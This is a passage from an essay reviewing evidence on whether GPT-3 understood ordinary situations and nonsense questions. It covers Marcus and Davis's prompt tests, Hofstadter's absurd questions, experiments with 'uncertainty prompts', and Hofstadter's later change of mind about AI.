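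They criticized Alexander for testing only prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020, since he could then find improvement but never deterioration. They had found some deterioration. For example, when a prompt described six frogs on a log, with two leaving and three joining, GPT-3 gave the correct total of seven in 2020 but gave five in 2022.

The list that Marcus and Davis published online in 2020 makes this criticism stronger than they made it. Two of Alexander's four clear successes were on prompts that the old model had already passed at one of its two temperature settings, but the article printed the failure from the other. At 0.7, the model had suggested taking the dining table apart, but the article printed the answer from 0, in which someone saws a door in half. For a prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, the model gave a reasonable continuation at 0, in which the butt gets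 stuck in the glass, but the article printed the answer from 0.7, which changes the subject to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. The online list included both answers to each prompt. Even so, anyone who reran the article's failures would probably have seen some of them turn into successes with no change in the model.

The comparison between 45% and 50% has a problem too. The figure for 2020 combines two settings, and the 2022 run used only one. A fairer comparison uses the same prompts throughout. These are the successes on the first 38 prompts that Summers-Stay had run at both settings and that Davis and Marcus ran again, by their own grading:

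| Model and temperature | Successes out of 38 |
|---|---|
| 2020 GPT-3, temperature 0 | 25 |
| 2020 GPT-3, temperature 0.7 | 7 |
| 2022 GPT-3, temperature 0.7 | 17 |

At the same temperature, the successes more than doubled. But the old model at temperature 0 did better than the new one at 0.7, so temperature 0 was not what made GPT-3 look bad in this set. At 0.7 it often began well and then drifted, which Marcus and Davis usually counted as a failure. One story correctly described moving a sack of potatoes to reach the flour underneath, but then added that someone had stolen the butter.

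These counts cover only about half of the prompts, with one run each. The other settings differed slightly between the two years, and the 2022 answers were often longer, which left more room for mistakes. One 2022 answer about a diner with no spoon sensibly included asking the waiter for one, but it failed because it also listed a fork as an alternative for eating soup. The gap between 7 and 25 is still too large to ignore, because the same model answered the same questions, and it shows that much of what the article presented as ignorance was inconsistency.

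This fits the view of nostalgebraist, who took a position between the two camps and thought that making models larger mostly removes noise from abilities small ones already show. It also fits Marcus's 2022 claim that the systems were not stable or trustworthy. It fits less well with his explanation that they had no model of the world at all, because a system with no relevant information should not get 25 of 38 such stories right at any temperature.

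### After GPT-3

A later commenter on *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* tried a newer system, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, on a kind of question that others in the thread had put to GPT-3. The commenter asked what would happen to a bullet fired straight up if gravity stopped after three seconds, and Bing correctly answered that it would rise forever. When gravity lasted five minutes instead, Bing worked out that the bullet would already be falling by then and would keep falling at a constant speed. It also made several arithmetic errors, one of which made the bullet ten times too fast. The commenter thought Bing did quite a bit better than GPT-3.

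In June 2025 Marcus was still arguing that such models have a basic flaw, now citing Apple's tests with the Tower of Hanoi. By then the models were failing at harder tasks. GPT-3 had lost track of some clothes at a dry cleaner's in 2020, while the newer models went wrong partway through a long series of moves. Alexander had written in 2022 that each larger model solves the old problems and the skeptics then find harder ones. Marcus replied at the time that his goalposts had not moved since *Rebooting AI*, which he and Davis finished before they had heard of GPT-2. He had expected GPT-4 to make fewer glaring errors, and guessed that it might take three paragraphs to make it fail instead of one.

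## Do Hofstadter's nonsense questions show that GPT-3 was clueless?

Marcus and Davis mostly described ordinary situations and judged whether GPT-3 continued them sensibly. Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender instead asked questions that seemed to have no sensible answer, to find out whether GPT-3 would notice. Hofstadter printed nine of the exchanges in The Economist in June 2022. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge made its second trip across Egypt, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. It dated Egypt's second trip across the bridge to 13 October 2017. It gave the world record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes, and said a violin would break into four parts if a jelly bean fell on it.

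Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He thought there were no concepts behind them, only a huge amount of absorbed text, and that GPT-3 babbled at random because that text included nothing about moving Egypt. In his view, most users missed this because they asked questions already answered in public text. He allowed that a network combining language with sight, hearing and physical action might eventually recognize absurd questions. He thought consciousness would also require a system to know its own habits, strengths and weaknesses as well as people know theirs, and that this was at least decades away.

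The article does not give the prompt or the settings. Gwern pointed out that if the nine questions came from one session, the first bad answer became part of the text GPT-3 was continuing and made further bad answers likely.

### How uncertainty prompts began

Kevin Lacker had seen the same behavior two years earlier. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, GPT-3 answered that his foot had two eyes, that the sun had one, and that you sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it said that it did.

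Some of its wrong answers were not random, though. GPT-3 named Queen Elizabeth I as US president in 1600, James I in 1620, Richard Bennett in 1650 and William Penn in 1700. Lacker noticed that each had been in charge of something connected with the future United States at around that time, and called them good guesses "in a sense". GPT-3 had relevant information, but nothing in the prompt suggested that it could reject a question.

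Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied to Lacker that GPT-3 wrote what the AI in the conversation would probably say, which was not necessarily right. He therefore added an opening that described a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of nonsense questions. Gwern named such prompts "uncertainty prompts." In *GPT-3*, he advised users to say in the prompt if they wanted the model to stop answering gibberish questions.

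Cammarata had not tried many prompts, so his success could have been luck. Arram Sabeti tested the method more thoroughly in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. He wrote a longer prompt with about a dozen worked examples, some normal and some nonsense, and set the temperature to 0. He removed each question before adding the next, so no answer could influence a later one. He counted whether GPT-3 treated each question as sensible or as nonsense, even if its answer was factually wrong:

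| Type of question | Example | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Common factual | What is the capital of California? | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated | Why do humans need to sleep? | 8 of 10 |
| Physically impossible | Can I walk to Mars? | 6 of 6 |
| Unknowable | What have I got in my pocket? | 5 of 10 |
| Nonsense | How much does red weigh? | 14 of 15 |

GPT-3 classified 43 of the 51 questions correctly, or 84%. Treating every question as sensible would have scored 71%. The only nonsense question that GPT-3 treated as sensible asked for the volume of a square, a mistake that Sabeti thought people probably make too. GPT-3 also rejected a question about how many eyes a foot has, but answered that a chicken has two and a spider has eight. It had answered the foot question seriously when Lacker asked it, so the new prompt brought out a distinction that GPT-3 could already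 make.

But it did not always make the distinction for the right reason. At first GPT-3 rejected a question about how a computer hard drive works. Sabeti realized that both examples in his prompt that began with "How" were nonsense, and when he added two sensible ones, the error disappeared. The score of 10 out of 10 for common questions reflects this fix. He then wrote eight sensible questions that resembled his nonsense examples, and GPT-3 rejected six of them, including one about why Hawaii has so many rainbows. He left these out of his totals.

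The prompt did not improve GPT-3's knowledge of physics either. Four of its six answers about physically impossible things were wrong, including that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox and that a person can walk to Mars. The question about the jelly bean and the violin also tests knowledge of physics. Its correct answer is that the violin stays in one piece, so permission to call the question nonsense would not necessarily help GPT-3 answer it.

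### Replies to Hofstadter on LessWrong

Within ten days of the article, a LessWrong user called rictic tried an uncertainty prompt on Hofstadter and Bender's questions. Without giving any worked examples, rictic told text-davinci-002 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about things that had actually happened. rictic flipped a coin before each turn to decide whether to ask a real question or a nonsense one, kept the default settings, and published the first and only attempt. GPT-3 reliably told the two kinds apart.

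rictic did not ask about walking across the English Channel, and noted that a Sudanese refugee had very nearly done it in 2015. Gwern went further and argued that the question was perfectly sensible. The refugee, Abdel Rahman Haroun, had walked through the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours, and Britain prosecuted him before granting him asylum. The cyclist Chris Froome had ridden through it, legally, in 55 minutes. By Gwern's reasoning, GPT-3's answer of 18 hours and 33 minutes was an ordinary factual error, which was not what Hofstadter had set out to find.

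When Gwern put the question to GPT-3 himself, using rictic's transcript as the prompt and best-of ranking over 20 samples, its answer was that a Polly Glynn had made the crossing in 1994. Glynn is a real British lawyer known for defending asylum seekers, and Gwern wondered whether GPT-3 was partly recalling Haroun's case, though that is a generous reading of one wrong name. Another user objected that an answer such as "humans can't walk on water" would have shown more understanding, despite being false. Gwern is right that the question has an answer, but this removes only one of Hofstadter's nine examples, and the one about moving Egypt across a bridge, for instance, is still nonsense.

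One user raised a more serious challenge by giving GPT-3 rictic's instruction and then asking sensible but obscure questions. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked to name President Warren Harding's great-grandparents and when asked the size of the house where the writer Lysander Spooner grew up. The user suspected that it was rejecting anything it could not look up.

Gwern blamed bad sampling, which had made later answers in the session worse, and reran the questions. At the default temperature of 0.7, GPT-3 named "Amos and Abigail Harding", which was wrong, though Amos was the name of a great-great-grandfather. Gwern continued from there with best-of ranking over 20 samples. GPT-3 gave good answers about the death of Richard I and Barack Obama's parents, and replied that there was no record of the size of Spooner's house. Gwern thought this was much better than the user's transcript and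 showed that "the capability is there".

Gwern's evidence is weaker than he made it sound. He counted 40 as the correct number of chromosomes in a ginkgo cell, but the other user looked it up and found 12 pairs, which makes 24. GPT-3 also answered each of the last five questions with some version of "there is no record". It gave that answer both to a question about an absurd undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa and to one about whether Galileo ever visited San Marino, a visit that may simply be undocumented. If answers reinforce each other, as Gwern himself says, the first of these replies made the other four more likely, so they are not five separate successes.

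### Davis's experiment

Ernest Davis (2022) similarly suspected that in rictic's result, GPT-3 might be separating common questions from unusual ones, not sense from nonsense. He also saw a flaw in the prompt. People naturally say "yo be real" to a meaningful question that nobody could be expected to answer, so the phrase could not show whether GPT-3 was marking a question as nonsense or as unanswerable.

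He therefore asked GPT-3 to give the answer if it knew it, "I don't know" if the question was meaningful but it didn't know the answer, and "yo be real" if the question was pure nonsense. He gave one example of each: who wrote the Gettysburg Address, what Lincoln's barber was called, and Hofstadter and Bender's question about pieces of sound in a cloud. He then asked 25 questions and published them all.

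GPT-3 answered seven of the 25 questions, five of them correctly. It replied "yo be real" to four. Davis judged three of those questions meaningful, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. GPT-3 replied "I don't know" to the remaining 14, even when the question was whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet or whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. Davis also tried some of the questions with rictic's exact prompt. GPT-3 rejected the same ones as before, and gave wrong answers where it had previously replied "I don't know".

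Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance at separating the three categories but was certainly not reliable, and he warned that the sample was very small. His prompt is another reason for caution, because it used only one example of each kind, and Sabeti had found that one or two examples can mislead GPT-3 about a whole class of questions. Another prompt might have produced fewer unnecessary replies of "I don't know".

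Even so, the experiment limits what rictic's transcript can show. GPT-3 could tell that something was odd about Hofstadter's questions, which is more than its earnest answers to them had suggested. But because it also rejected the question about muses and planets, it has not shown that it knows what makes a question meaningless.

### Does it matter that someone had to tell GPT-3 it could object?

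One LessWrong user defended Hofstadter's inference with an argument about probabilities. Nonsense questions are rare in the text that GPT-3 learned from, so before reading a question it should treat nonsense as very unlikely. The user guessed at a probability of 1 in 10,000. An announcement that some questions will be nonsense might raise this to 1 in 3. Suppose that GPT-3 objects once it reaches 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. The evidence in the question must then multiply the odds by:

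- without the announcement: 4 ÷ (1/9,999), or about 40,000
- with the announcement: 4 ÷ (1/2) = 8

Someone who knows what countries and bridges are can easily reach the higher figure, because no country fits on a bridge. A program could reach the lower figure by much simpler methods, such as detecting that "Obama" and "prime number" seldom appear in the same sentence. On this view, the uncertainty prompt made the test so much easier that passing it no longer required understanding.

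Davis's results partly support this. Dutch paintings and hot dog stands seldom appear in the same sentence either, and GPT-3 wrongly rejected a question that combined them. But it handled some other unusual combinations correctly, answering that Seoul has more residents than Minnesota has lakes and that Lady Gaga's lawyer does not own the Golden Gate Bridge.

The argument is less convincing as a defense of the original article, because it works only if GPT-3 would have objected to nonsense it recognized. A person writing a comic quiz knows that Egypt cannot cross a bridge and supplies a date anyway. The defender replied that GPT-3 predicts human writing, so it must also predict whether a person would object. But that depends on the kind of text. In a quiz where every earlier question has received a confident answer, even a writer who has noticed the problem is unlikely to object. An earnest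 answer therefore can't show whether GPT-3 failed to recognize the nonsense or recognized it and played along.

Hofstadter's stronger claim was that GPT-3 had no idea of its own ignorance. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) tested something close to this in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in each of its answers to mathematics problems. Its stated confidence was well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time, and it remained moderately calibrated on different types of problem. They also found evidence that this skill drew on what GPT-3 had learned before the extra training. Gwern had made a similar point on LessWrong, arguing that a mere database could not be calibrated and that a few examples could not turn one into a model of the world. Calibration in arithmetic is hard to reconcile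 with GPT-3 having no information about its own reliability, though it does not show that GPT-3 could recognize an absurd question about Egypt.

### ChatGPT and Hofstadter's change of mind

LessWrong users reported that ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's questions correctly, objecting to them by default without an uncertainty prompt. Its training on human ratings could have taught it that an objection is an acceptable reply, improved its ability to recognize nonsense, or both. One user pointed out that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot still often made things up.

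Hofstadter gave a very different account of AI in an interview posted on 29 June 2023, about a year after his article. Gwern published long extracts from it in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. Hofstadter said it was traumatic to watch his core beliefs collapse. He had once expected machines to need hundreds of years to approach the human mind, but now he thought they might leave humanity behind in perhaps five years or perhaps twenty. This terrified him. Systems such as GPT-4 still made too many mistakes for him to call them more intelligent than people, but he felt that something in them merited the word "I".

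Hofstadter was especially surprised that signals in these networks travel in only one direction, because he would never have expected such a design to produce deep thinking. In *I Am a Strange Loop* he had explained the self as a system that refers back to itself. Commenters on Gwern's post replied that a language model does have a loop of a kind, because each token it writes becomes input for the next.

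Gwern thought the interview deserved attention because many people had trusted Hofstadter's criticisms of GPT-2 and GPT-3. He said Hofstadter had been expressing such fears in private since at least 2014. The reasons Hofstadter gave were the progress of machines in chess, Go, translation and writing, not a new reading of his nine exchanges. His change of mind is evidence about how far AI had come by 2023, but it doesn't settle what GPT-3 understood in 2022.
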